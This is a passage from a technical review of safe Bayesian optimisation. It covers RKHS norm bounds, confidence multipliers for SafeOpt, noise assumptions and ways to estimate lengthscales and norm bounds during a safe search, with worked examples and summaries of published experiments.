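In the frequentist reading, g is a fixed, unknown function and only the noise is random. The guarantee must hold with probability at least 1 − δ for each function in some class. The GP formulas are used only to fit a curve and measure distance from the data. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, call the prior "only an aid to algorithm design". The engineer specifies the class by giving an upper bound B on the RKHS norm of g.

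### The RKHS norm

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of a kernel is the set of functions that one can build from copies of that kernel. Fix one setting c and plot k(x, c) against x. For the squared exponential, the result is a bell-shaped bump of width l centred at c. A function made of one bump, g(x) = a·k(x, c), has norm |a|√ν. For a function made of two bumps, with coefficients a₁ and a₂,

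‖g‖² = ν(a₁² + a₂² + 2a₁a₂r),

where r is the correlation between the values at the two centres. With ν = 1, two bumps of height 1 that are far apart have a norm of 1.41. If they share a centre, they form a single bump of height 2, with norm 2.

The norm measures roughness because a function that changes quickly needs large bumps of opposite sign. Suppose the margin is 1 at one gain and −1 at another, one lengthscale away. The function of smallest norm with these two values is the sum of a positive and a negative bump, each 2.5 high, and its norm is 2.3. If the gains are only a fifth of a lengthscale apart, the bumps nearly cancel, so each has to be about 50 high, and the norm rises to 10.

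Longer sums follow the same rule, with one term for each pair of bumps. The RKHS also contains the limits of such sums. If the prior mean is zero, the posterior mean is a finite sum of bumps. For most common kernels, such sums can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, but the norm may grow without limit as the approximation improves.

If g is in the RKHS of a squared-exponential kernel, its norm limits its height and slope everywhere, with |g(x)| ≤ ‖g‖√ν and a slope of at most ‖g‖√ν/l. On the machine axis, with ν = 1 and l = 0.2, suppose that at the factory gain the margin is 1.5 and falls by 10 per unit of gain. The norm is then at least √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, and it could be much larger if the margin varies sharply elsewhere. Knowing a few values and slopes therefore gives a lower bound on the norm, but the safety theorems need an upper bound.

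The two readings cover different functions, and neither guarantee implies the other. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a function drawn from a GP has, with probability one, an infinite norm in the RKHS of that GP's own kernel, because random draws are rougher than the functions in the RKHS. An engineer who believes that g is a typical draw from the prior therefore cannot give a finite B.

### From the norm to β

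Chowdhury and Gopalan split the error of the posterior mean into a part caused by noise and a part that would remain without it, which is at most ‖g‖σ(x). With noise-free measurements, β = B would therefore be enough. The published formulas differ mainly in what they add for noise.

For the frequentist case, Srinivas and colleagues proved that this multiplier is valid:

β = √(2B² + 300 γ ln³(n/δ)).

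Here γ is the maximum information gain from SafeOpt's convergence theorem. It is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/τ²) over all choices of n settings, and for smooth kernels it grows slowly with n. The theorem requires noise that never exceeds a known limit. The factor 300 comes from the proof technique and makes the intervals extremely wide.

Chowdhury and Gopalan reduced the multiplier to

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

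The noise must be R-sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Noise that always lies between −R and R meets this condition. The theorem sets the model's noise variance τ² slightly above 1. With B = 2, R = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the earlier formula gives a multiplier of about 630 at the thirtieth iteration, and the theorem's formula gives 6.2.

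Because γ refers to the most informative settings that anyone could have chosen, it is hard to compute and larger than necessary. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced it with a quantity that depends only on the settings actually evaluated. As Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, restate it, the multiplier is

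β = B + (R/τ) √(ln det((m/τ²)K + mI) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

with m equal to 1 or τ², whichever is larger. The determinant grows as the evaluations cover more of the range, and grows little when the engineer repeats a setting.

The 2024 paper also derives a slightly tighter bound from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis, written five years before Chowdhury and Gopalan's work. This bound has the same form but with m = 1 for every τ, so the two bounds differ only when τ² is above 1. Few machine-learning papers had used it, and according to Fiedler and colleagues, *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) rediscovered it.

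Anyone implementing these bounds should check the printed formulas. The 2021 paper omits the division by τ, so β is too small when τ is below 1. The 2024 paper's displayed version of the thesis bound includes the log determinant twice, so β is larger than necessary, though the next line of the derivation includes it only once.

Suppose the engineer tuning the machine axis has tested only the factory gain and measured 1.5, with R = τ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and B = 2.5. The noise term is 3.3, so β is 5.8. The safe set ends at a gain of about 0.35, compared with 0.43 for β = 2. With B = 5, it ends at 0.33. If B is above about 11.7, the pessimistic bound is negative even at the factory gain.

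In these formulas, R must be at least as large as the real noise requires, but the engineer can choose τ freely. Setting τ too low narrows the intervals, but it also raises the ratio R/τ, which widens them again. A constant β does not correct for this, which is why an underestimated noise variance was dangerous in the earlier examples. If there are several constraints, each needs its own B and R.

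### How the kernel changes the meaning of B

Multiplying the kernel variance ν by c divides the norm of every function by √c. For example, a single kernel bump with coefficient a has squared norm a²ν. Under the scaled kernel, the same bump has coefficient a/c, so its squared norm is (a/c)²·cν = a²ν/c. A function with norm 2 under ν = 1 therefore has norm 1 under ν = 4.

The variance and the norm bound are therefore partly the same choice. If the engineer multiplies both ν and τ² by c, the posterior mean stays the same, σ rises by a factor of √c, and the correct β falls by the same factor, so the intervals do not change. If the engineer multiplies only ν by c, the model also gives the measurements more weight relative to the prior, and the intervals change. Readers cannot tell how complex a function a paper allows for if it reports B without ν.

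The lengthscale has a less regular effect. The table lists the norm of a margin curve that is a single bell shape of height 1 and width 0.2, under squared-exponential kernels with different lengthscales and ν fixed at 1.

| Lengthscale of the kernel | Norm of the same curve |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.23 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.28 | 1.89 |
| 0.283 or more | infinite |

A bound of B = 2 is correct for this curve at l = 0.28, but at l = 0.29 the curve is not in the RKHS, so no finite bound is correct.

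B may have to rise if the model's lengthscale is shorter than the true one, although Fiedler and colleagues concluded in 2021 that their bound stays valid with the same B. In the table, halving the lengthscale from 0.20 to 0.10 raised the norm by 23%. For each parameter tuned, the norm can grow by at most a factor of the square root of the ratio of the longer lengthscale to the shorter. Multiplying B by 1.41 therefore restores the guarantee for one parameter and a halved lengthscale.

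Their simulations also show that the danger lies in assuming too long a lengthscale. They generated 50 functions, drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 50 points for each, and counted how often a function left its interval. None did when the true lengthscale was 0.5 and the model lengthscale was 0.2. When the true lengthscale was 0.2, the model lengthscale was 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the failure rate exceeded 1% for 6 of the 50 functions. The formula for β made this slightly worse, because a longer lengthscale gives a smaller determinant and therefore a smaller β, 4.16 instead of 4.45.

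The same paper derives wider intervals that remain valid if the model's kernel differs from the true one by at most a known amount. These intervals contained every function in every repetition, but their average width was about 95, while the functions' values all lay between −2 and 2. No search could expand its safe set with intervals that wide.

### Testing a constant β

A constant β does not depend on the norm, the noise or the permitted failure probability, and it stays fixed as data accumulate, whereas the theoretical values grow. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues reported that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a heuristic constant, typically 2, 3 or 4, so the published safety theorems did not apply to them.

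They first tested how often intervals with β = 2 fail. They generated 100 functions with norm 10 from a squared-exponential kernel, and for each function drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements. The model used the correct kernel and lengthscale. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets gave intervals that missed the function somewhere. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the intervals failed very often for some functions and rarely for others. A function with norm 10 can take values as large as 10, but far from any data the interval runs only from −2 to 2.

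SafeOpt itself was also run, because an invalid interval doesn't always lead to an unsafe evaluation. As in the original algorithm, one function was both objective and constraint. The threshold was slightly below the function's average, and SafeOpt was given a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope. Each of the 100 functions had 10,000 runs of 20 iterations.

The researchers compared β = 2 with Real-β-SafeOpt, their name for the original algorithm with β computed from the thesis bound. They set δ to 0.01 and tried three bounds on the norm: its true value of 10, a quarter of that value, and twice that value. In the table, performance is how far the function's value at the recommended setting lies above the threshold, as a share of the greatest possible distance above it.

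| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Real-β, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Real-β, B = 10 (true) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Real-β, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

The paper's text focuses mostly on the worst of the 100 functions, on which β = 2 caused violations in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. The average was about a seventh as high. The worst case is still the relevant one for the frequentist guarantee, which requires a failure rate of at most 1% for each function separately. With B = 2.5, the average failure rate was below 1%, at 0.86%, but one function had violations in 1,338 of 10,000 runs.

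With the true norm as its bound, Real-β-SafeOpt had no violations in a million runs, although its guarantee allowed 10,000. This caution kept nearly a third of the runs from ever starting to explore. A bound of twice the true norm raised that share to two thirds.

Even with a correct norm bound, Real-β-SafeOpt again made unsafe evaluations when the model's lengthscale was four times too long. How often is unclear, because the paper reports violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 9.43% of runs for the worst function, and an average cannot exceed the worst case. When the lengthscale was right, using a squared-exponential model for functions from a Matérn 3/2 kernel made almost no difference to performance.

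To use Real-β-SafeOpt on a real machine, an engineer would have to supply B, an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the unknown function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) reviews the known mathematical descriptions of this norm and finds none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into such a bound. Some express the norm through the function's frequency content, which helps intuition but requires knowing the whole function. Others approximate it from values at finitely many points, which gives only lower bounds and requires exact values. The paper concludes that engineers cannot at present bound the norm reliably. Other researchers estimate the norm from data during the search. Fiedler and colleagues instead propose LoSBO, which bases safety on a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit.

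### The case for a constant β

Constant multipliers have worked better in practice than these tests might suggest. For example, the quadrotor search of Berkenkamp and colleagues used a constant β and had no unsafe evaluations. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge such successes and call a constant β a useful heuristic. They suggest that SafeOpt, as used in practice, gives "cautious" behaviour but does not enforce a hard safety constraint.

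A constant β can also be valid for a suitable kernel. Without noise, β = 2 is correct for every function with a norm of at most 2. The test functions had a norm of 10, so the experiment used β = 2 far outside that range. Raising the variance ν from 1 to 25 would reduce the norm of those functions to 2. Cautious kernel settings can therefore replace a large B, and engineers have more experience choosing a variance than a norm, but they still cannot check whether their choice is cautious enough.

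Valid intervals are also wider than their assumptions require. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) compares GP intervals with the narrowest deterministic intervals that the same limits on norm and noise allow. In one test, with evaluations on a grid, a norm bound of 1,200 and noise of at most 5, the GP intervals had an average width of 1,090, compared with 20 for the optimal ones. Doubling the norm bound almost doubled the GP width but raised the optimal width only to 24. Much of the width of a valid GP interval therefore comes from the form μ ± βσ, in which the norm bound B multiplies the whole standard deviation.

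Even the Bayesian multiplier can be larger than is useful. In ordinary optimisation on functions drawn from the correct prior, Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing β² by 5, which reduces the multiplier by a factor of 2.2. Those tests had no safety constraints, so they are evidence only about speed.

Fiedler and colleagues argue that a hard safety requirement rules out finding a good constant by trial and error, since the trials could damage the machine. They decline to rank the performance of heuristic SafeOpt against Real-β-SafeOpt because they think the two solve different problems. Their argument is a fair objection to quoting a 95% or 99% guarantee for a run with β = 2, but a weaker objection to using β = 2 on a machine that can survive an occasional violation, especially if a valid bound would keep the search from moving beyond its seed.

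### Noise of unknown form

The formulas also need a value for R, but no R is valid for noise whose tails are too heavy for any Gaussian to dominate. Occasional extreme readings can produce such tails. The scenario method that Tokmak and colleagues published in December 2025 replaces R with a limit computed from simulated noise. A computer must be able to draw samples from the noise distribution, but the distribution can be heavy-tailed and can vary with the setting.

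Before each update, the algorithm draws noise samples and uses the largest absolute value as the noise limit for that evaluation. The theory gives the number of samples needed to ensure, with confidence 1 − κ across all iterations, that the real noise exceeds this limit with probability at most p. For one function, with p = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, the first evaluation needs 71 samples and the thirtieth needs 135. Drawing them on a computer takes almost no computation, but an engineer could not collect that many by repeating real experiments.

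If ε̄₁, …, ε̄ₙ are the limits for n evaluations, the multiplier is

β = B + (√s/τ) √(ε̄₁² + … + ε̄ₙ²),

where s is the largest eigenvalue of K(K + τ²I)⁻¹ and is always below 1. The first term is still the norm of the function, which the method assumes the engineer knows. The norm also takes the place of the Lipschitz constant in this algorithm. The safe set grows according to the limit that the norm puts on the difference between two function values, so an error in B affects safety twice.

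Tokmak and colleagues state their guarantee for a whole run with probability 1 − p, but p limits the chance of excess noise at each evaluation separately. An engineer who wants 95% safety over 30 evaluations would be prudent to divide 0.05 by 30, which raises the number of samples at the thirtieth evaluation to about 8,500 but still takes little computation. A more serious problem is that the second term grows with the square root of n if the noise limits stay roughly constant. SafeOpt's convergence proof requires β to grow more slowly than that, so the method may remain safe without any guarantee of finding the best reachable setting.

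In one synthetic test, the noise followed a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution whose scale increased with the setting. The scenario method stayed safe, while SafeOpt with the usual sub-Gaussian bound made unsafe evaluations. However, that bound used a noise parameter R of 0.00001, thousands of times smaller than the noise over most of the range. The test therefore mainly shows the effect of a badly wrong R and provides little evidence about the effect of heavy tails. With small uniform noise and a correct R, the two methods performed about equally well.

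The researchers also tuned two controller parameters for a simulated Franka robot arm, with no violation in 200 iterations. They had scaled their synthetic functions to a norm of exactly 1, so B = 1 was correct there. They also used B = 1 for the robot, where the true norm is unknown.

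## Can the settings be estimated while the search runs?

An engineer who cannot specify a lengthscale or a norm bound in advance could try to estimate it from the evaluations. This is routine in ordinary GP regression but harder in a safe search, because nearly all the evaluations come from inputs that satisfy the constraints, and the estimate then determines how far beyond those inputs the search may go.

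### Maximising the marginal likelihood

The usual method is to choose the hyperparameters that maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the prior assigns to the measurements. In the notation used so far, its logarithm is

ln p(y) = −½ (y − **m**)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (y − **m**) − ½ ln det(K + τ²I) − (n/2) ln 2π.

The first term rewards a prior that fits the data. The second penalises a flexible prior, which spreads its probability over many possible data sets. The maximum therefore tends to be at the smoothest prior that still explains the measurements.

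On the machine axis, suppose the engineer measures a margin of 1.5 at the factory gain of 0.30 and then 1.4 at 0.35. The model is the same as in the first worked example on this axis, except that the lengthscale is now unknown. Noise alone could explain the difference between the two readings, so the likelihood keeps rising as the lengthscale grows, and no finite lengthscale maximises it. The table gives the likelihood as a share of the value it approaches for very long lengthscales.

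| Lengthscale | Relative likelihood | Safe set ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

If the frame resonates at gains between 0.62 and 0.70, the model with l = 0.5 certifies some of those gains as safe, and the model with l = 1 certifies all of them. The two readings give little evidence for choosing between these models. Even at l = 0.2, the likelihood is more than half its maximum, but maximisation discards that information. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2022) describes this failure as common when there are few data. The likelihood then falls off slowly on either side of its maximum, so the true lengthscale may be much shorter than the estimate.

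More evaluations in the same region may not improve the estimate. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, trace the problem to the stationary kernel. Functions drawn from a GP with such a kernel vary at a similar rate everywhere, so under the model the lengthscale in one small region is evidence about the whole range. A fixed function in the kernel's RKHS need not vary so evenly. Their example is nearly a straight line except for one bump, which contains the maximum. An ordinary GP-UCB search collected data away from the bump and estimated lengthscales that were far too long, although the prior favoured short ones, and the resulting confidence intervals missed the bump. A machine's margin has a similar shape, with a dip instead of a bump, if it is flat at low gains and collapses at a resonance.

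### Adding a hyperprior

A milder remedy is to put a hyperprior on the hyperparameters, which is a probability distribution that gives more weight to plausible values. Maximum-a-posteriori (MAP) estimation then maximises ln p(y) plus the logarithm of the hyperprior's density. Common choices for lengthscales are a box with hard limits, a gamma distribution and a log-normal distribution. Stenger and colleagues recommend MAP estimation as a starting point for ordinary controller tuning, because maximising ln p(y) alone can give values that contradict engineering knowledge, such as an extremely small or large noise variance.

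In the example above, the estimated lengthscale depends almost entirely on the hyperprior, because two similar readings cannot correct a hyperprior favouring lengthscales that are too short or too long. Under a log-normal hyperprior for l with a median of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in ln l, maximising over ln l gives a lengthscale of about 0.23, and the safe set ends at 0.50, well short of the resonance. With a median of 1 and the same spread, the estimate stays at about 1, and the safe set again includes the resonance.

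Hyperpriors that suit ordinary optimisation can also be wrong for a safety constraint. Stenger and colleagues report that pushing the estimate towards longer lengthscales has worked very well on problems with many parameters. Longer lengthscales are dangerous in the model of g, so an engineer should check a hyperprior tuned on optimisation benchmarks before using it there.

An engineer can also average the predictions over all plausible hyperparameters instead of picking one set. This fully Bayesian treatment accounts for the flat likelihood, but it still depends on the stationary model. In the example with the bump, Berkenkamp and colleagues averaged over sampled lengthscales, and the intervals still did not contain the function.

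### Shrinking the lengthscale on a schedule

If data cannot reveal that the lengthscale is too long, an algorithm can shorten it anyway. Berkenkamp and colleagues do this in A-GP-UCB, a version of GP-UCB for ordinary optimisation. It starts from a guessed lengthscale l₀ and norm bound B₀, and at iteration t it uses

l = l₀ / g(t) and B = b(t) g(t)ᵈ B₀.

Here d is the number of parameters, and g(t) and b(t) are scaling functions that start at 1 and grow without limit (this g is not the safety constraint). A function in the RKHS stays in it when the lengthscale is shortened, and the factor g(t)ᵈ more than offsets the rise in its norm. So once the lengthscale is short enough and the norm bound large enough for the true function, they remain so for the rest of the run.

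The theorem bounds the sum of the regrets over all evaluations by two terms. The first covers the iterations before the model is rich enough, when the intervals may miss the function. There are finitely many of these iterations, and each adds at most 2B to the sum, where B is the true norm bound. The second term is the usual GP-UCB bound, which is larger here because the shrinking lengthscales cause extra exploration. With a squared-exponential kernel, halving the lengthscale can multiply the information still to be collected by 2ᵈ. If g and b grow slowly enough, for example like ln t, the average regret still tends to zero.

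The first phase can be long. The published algorithm starts with a lengthscale equal to the width of the range. If the true lengthscale is a fifth of that, g(t) = ln t must reach 5, which takes about 148 evaluations. If it is a tenth, g(t) must reach 10, which takes about 22,000 evaluations. The paper acknowledges that such a schedule may be useless with a small budget and proposes adaptive schedules that shorten the lengthscale faster when the estimated regret falls below a chosen reference curve.

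This works well for ordinary optimisation, because the effect of a finite number of bad evaluations on the average disappears over time. In a safe search, those are the evaluations that break the machine. The schedule starts with the longest lengthscale and the narrowest intervals, then widens the intervals later, although they should be widest at the start. For this reason, Capone and colleagues reject the approach for safety-critical use. Reversing the schedule would be safer at first, but the algorithm would then need evidence to justify a longer lengthscale, and evaluations in the safe region do not provide it.

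### An error bound for a whole region of lengthscales

Capone and colleagues keep every lengthscale that the data leave plausible and build one interval wide enough for all of them. The method takes the Bayesian reading, in which the lengthscale comes from a hyperprior and the function is then a draw from a GP with that lengthscale. It has four steps:

1. Multiply the marginal likelihood by the hyperprior and normalise the product, which gives the posterior distribution of the lengthscale.
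2. Find a lower limit l′ and an upper limit l″ that enclose a share 1 − δ of this distribution. With several parameters, each has its own pair of limits.
3. Choose any working lengthscale between the limits, such as the most likely one, and use it for the posterior mean μ.
4. Compute the standard deviation σ′ with the shortest lengthscale, l′.

Now let β be a multiplier that would be valid with probability 1 − ρ for any single known lengthscale in the region. For one parameter, the theorem states that with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ),

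|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √(l″/l′) · (β + 2‖y‖/τ) · σ′(x) at every x,

where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared measurements. With several parameters, the ratio l″/l′ becomes the product of the ratios for all of them. The term 2‖y‖/τ allows for the difference between the working mean and the mean that the true lengthscale would have given. The method extends to an unknown kernel variance and noise variance if these have hyperpriors too, and other researchers have since extended it to several related tasks.

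The theorem requires a stationary kernel whose Fourier transform never increases with frequency, such as the squared exponential or a Matérn kernel. Under this condition, a kernel with a shorter lengthscale, scaled up by the ratio of the two lengthscales, has at least as much power at every frequency as the kernel with the longer lengthscale. Its scaled standard deviation is therefore at least as large everywhere, so the single value l′ can be used in place of the whole region.

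The hyperprior matters a great deal when the data are few. With the two readings from the machine axis and a uniform hyperprior for l between 0.05 and 1, the shortest region holding 95% of the posterior starts at l′ = 0.16. If the engineer tries to assume less by extending the hyperprior to 5, the region starts at 0.43. The added lengthscales correspond only to very smooth functions, and they take probability away from the short lengthscales that safety depends on. This makes a wide uniform hyperprior a bold choice here, even though it may look neutral.

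The multiplier is also far too large to use. With l between 0.16 and 1 and β = 2, it is about 108, so even at the factory gain the interval is ±10 around a reading of 1.5. Capone and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical factor is very large. They allow a smaller second term if the means for different lengthscales are close, and they found empirically that the ratio factor could be dropped for the squared-exponential kernel.

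In their tests, they used the same constant for all methods and took only σ′ from the theorem. Their multiplier is the square root of β, so their β of 2 means 1.41 standard deviations. The tests used standard regression data, with randomly chosen training points, uniform hyperpriors for most data sets and δ = 0.05. The table shows the share of test points outside the intervals.

| Data (training points) | Most likely hyperparameters | Fully Bayesian | Region bound |
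|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices (50) | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Boston house prices (450) | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Mauna Loa CO₂ (50) | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wine quality (200) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Sarcos robot arm (850) | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

The region bound was at least as good as the alternatives on every data set, and the difference was large on the robot-arm data, which have 21 inputs. Some of the miss rates are better than they look, because an interval of 1.41 standard deviations would miss 16% of the time even with a perfect model. On the Boston data, the miss rate probably rises with the size of the training set because the scoring compares noisy test values with intervals for the noise-free function. The comparison leaves out the widths of the intervals, and wider intervals always miss less often. It therefore doesn't measure how much a search would slow down.

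In a second test, a simulated one-link robot arm had to follow a target using a controller whose gains depended on the width of the intervals. With 10 training points, the region bound kept the tracking error within the required limit over 100 simulations, while the other two methods did not. Neither test was a safe search, in which the algorithm chooses its own data and stays near the seed.

### Estimating the norm from random functions

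*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the other unknown setting, the norm bound B, while keeping the kernel and its lengthscale fixed. Its algorithm generates many random functions that agree with the data and uses their norms to estimate how large the true norm could plausibly be. The norm of the posterior mean cannot serve as an upper bound because it tends to be below the true norm.

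At each iteration it proceeds as follows:

1. It builds a random function as a sum of at least 500 kernel bumps over the full range. The bumps away from the data have random centres and random coefficients between −1 and 1.
2. It places one further bump at each evaluated setting and solves for the coefficients of these bumps, so that the whole function passes through the measurements, give or take simulated noise.
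3. It computes the norm of the function, which follows exactly from the centres and coefficients.
4. It repeats this for m functions, sorts the norms, discards some of the largest and takes the largest remaining norm as B.
5. It puts B into the usual formula for β and runs a SafeOpt step. The norm also takes over the role of the Lipschitz constant.

A small neural network gives a second estimate of the norm, which serves only as a minimum for B. The guarantee does not depend on this estimate.

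The number of discarded norms, r, comes from the scenario approach, a branch of optimisation theory that turns random samples into probability statements. Suppose the true norm is one more draw from the same distribution as the m random norms. B is too low to be useful if more than a share γ of that distribution lies above it. The chance of ending up with such a B is at most the chance that r or fewer of m independent draws fall in the top share γ, so the algorithm chooses the largest r for which

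Σᵢ₌₀ʳ C(m, i) γⁱ (1 − γ)ᵐ⁻ⁱ ≤ κ,

with C(m, i) the number of ways to choose i items from m. With confidence 1 − κ, which refers to the luck of the random functions, B then exceeds the true norm with probability at least 1 − γ.

The theorem requires m to be large enough to discard one norm. Setting r = 1 in the sum gives the condition

(1 − γ)ᵐ⁻¹ (1 + γ(m − 1)) ≤ κ.

For γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, 63 random functions give 0.0105, which is slightly above κ, and 64 give 0.0096, so 64 are enough. The experiments used 1,000, which lets the algorithm discard just under 80 of the largest norms, so B is roughly the 92nd percentile of the norms.

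The final theorem also accounts for the noise. With confidence at least 1 − κ, all evaluations in a run are safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ). The experiments use γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, which gives 89%, so the guarantee allows a violation in about one run in nine. SafeOpt's guarantee, with a correct norm bound and the same δ, allows a violation in one run in a hundred.

The argument that extends the guarantee from one iteration to a whole run is weaker than the theorem suggests. The proof keeps the smallest B found so far and assumes it is as reliable as any single bound. But the smallest of 30 bounds, each of which may be too low with probability γ, is more likely to be too low than any one of them. An engineer could guard against this by dividing γ and κ by the number of evaluations. For 30 evaluations, this raises the minimum from 64 random functions to about 3,100, which still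 takes little computation, but it also raises B. Anyone implementing the method would also need to correct the printed algorithm, which keeps the larger of the old and new bounds instead of the smaller. Because the first bound is infinite, B would otherwise stay infinite.

### Local norms and the tests

A single norm for the whole range can be very large, because the roughest part of the function determines it, and that part is often in the unsafe region. The full version of the algorithm therefore draws several boxes of increasing size around each evaluated setting and estimates a separate norm in each. It then evaluates the useful setting with the highest uncertainty across all boxes. Each box has its own grid, which makes the method practical with more parameters.

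Tokmak and colleagues first checked the norm estimate alone. They generated 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10 and added evaluations at random settings. The estimated bound came closer to the true norm as the data grew. It was too low for 2 of the 200 functions, or 1%, compared with the 10% that γ allows.

They then ran a complete search on one synthetic function with a norm of 5. Their algorithm found the optimum without an unsafe evaluation. SafeOpt evaluated unsafe settings with B = 1, and with B = 25 it failed to reach the optimum in the same number of iterations. These values of B are guesses of a fifth and five times the true norm, so the experiment compares the algorithm only with SafeOpt given a bad guess.

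The next tests used six standard simulators, from a pole balanced on a cart to a four-legged walker. The researchers trained a controller for each by reinforcement learning and then changed the physics, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander or lengthening the pole. The old controller still worked but was no longer the best, and the search had to tune between one and eight correction terms. The algorithm improved the reward in all six without violating the constraint. SafeOpt often broke the constraint with a small norm and mostly stalled with a large one. On the two walking robots, which had six and eight parameters, SafeOpt barely moved even with the small norm. Its grid of eight or five points per parameter was too coarse, so the algorithm's advantage there came from its local grids rather than from the estimated norm.

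On hardware, they tuned two gains of a Furuta pendulum, a pendulum that a motor balances upright on a rotating arm. The controller improved considerably in 30 iterations, and every experiment was safe. They again chose the lengthscale by hand, setting it to 0.2, twice the value in most of the other experiments.

### Are the true norm and the random norms alike?

The guarantee assumes that, given the data, the true norm and the random norms are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since the true function is fixed and nobody can sample from whatever produced it. They conclude that although the method's intervals come from frequentist theory, the method is essentially Bayesian, because the random functions amount to a prior on the true function. However, a guessed norm bound also restricts the function, and it never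 improves with data.

Without noise, the true function and every random function each split into two parts. The first is the smoothest function that passes through the measurements, so it is the same for all the functions. The second is zero at every evaluated setting. The squared norm of each function is the sum of the squared norms of its parts. The prior enters through the second part of the random functions, whose size depends on where the engineer ran tests and on the recipe for the random bumps, but not on the measured values. The measurements so far give no information about the second part of the true function.

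The bound therefore holds only if the recipe produces hidden parts as large as the real one. Before any data are collected, a sum of N bumps with coefficients between −1 and 1 has a typical norm of √(Nν/3), which is 13 for N = 500 and ν = 1. Allowing coefficients between −2 and 2 would double it. In the machine example with a single reading of 1.5, a norm bound above about 11.7 stopped the search before it began, so a global estimate of 13 would be of little use at first. The local boxes solve this partly by construction, because the algorithm uses fewer bumps in a smaller box. A box of width 0.1 gets 50 bumps, which reduces the typical norm to 4.

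Whether such numbers are large enough depends on the kernel. Suppose the margin is 1 at a gain of 0.58, −1 at 0.66 and 1 again at 0.74. With the Matérn 3/2 kernel and l = 0.1, used in most of the experiments, a function with these values can have a norm as low as 3.3, well within the range the global recipe generates. With a squared-exponential kernel and l = 0.2, the norm is at least 18, and the recipe would often produce a bound that is too low. A good estimate of B therefore still depends on a well-chosen lengthscale.

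The experiments test this assumption only weakly. The 200 functions in the norm test were sums of random kernel bumps, so the assumption was close to true by design. A further test with a different kernel produced no violations, but it used only the one synthetic function. The simulators and the pendulum are better evidence because they were not built from kernels, but they show only that the recipe was conservative enough for seven systems.

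### Sampling whole functions instead of norms

In April 2026, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues dropped the norm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*. If an algorithm can already generate random functions that agree with the data, it can compute the uncertainty directly from them. At each setting on a grid, the lower limit is the smallest value among the random functions, and the upper limit is the largest. These limits form a tube around the unknown function and replace μ ± βσ, so the method needs neither B nor β. A setting counts as safe if its lower limit satisfies the constraint.

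The engineer describes the unknown function as a weighted sum of chosen basis functions and specifies a probability distribution for the weights. The algorithm draws weights and simulated noise, then changes the weights as little as possible to make the function fit the measurements. If the basis functions are kernel bumps and the weights are Gaussian, the model is close to a GP. Other choices can describe functions that no ordinary kernel suits. In one demonstration with step-shaped basis functions and heavy-tailed weights, the tube contained a function with jumps. A constraint that switches abruptly from safe to unsafe would need a model like this.

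The scenario approach again gives the number of random functions. Under the standard formula, this number grows with the size of the grid and reaches 21,338 for 1,000 settings, a failure probability of 0.1 and κ = 0.001. Most of these functions never touch the edge of the tube, so a refined version of the theory adjusts the number according to how many do. In the same example, 28 functions determined the tube and 674 were enough, after 1,877 draws in total. The tube was also narrower over most of the range with fewer functions.

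The new guarantee is weaker in that it covers each iteration separately rather than the whole run. With confidence 1 − κ, the next evaluation is safe with probability at least 1 − ν, where ν is a chosen failure probability and not the kernel variance. With ν = 0.1, as in the experiments, the theorem would permit an average of two unsafe evaluations in a run of 20. The paper also describes the earlier norm-based guarantees as marginal with respect to the unknown function, meaning that they hold on average over functions, as in the Bayesian reading. The guarantee for the tubes also holds on average over functions.

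The researchers tested the algorithm on the Furuta pendulum again, this time with the constraints separate from the reward. The arm had to stay within 90 degrees and the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright. Starting from one safe setting, the algorithm ran 20 experiments without a violation and found a controller with much smaller oscillations. A search on one synthetic function also stayed safe for 30 evaluations and found the optimum.

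For the pendulum, the gains were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the basis functions were Matérn 3/2 bumps with a lengthscale of 0.01, and the weights had a standard deviation of 0.1. Tokmak and colleagues fixed the lengthscale and the standard deviation before the first experiment, and they leave the effect of a wrong model to future work. The lengthscale is short enough to make the search cautious, but the 20 evaluations were not used to check it. An engineer with a different machine would have to choose both values again, and would need information from outside the search to choose them well.

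## How can data from earlier tasks fix the lengthscale and variance?

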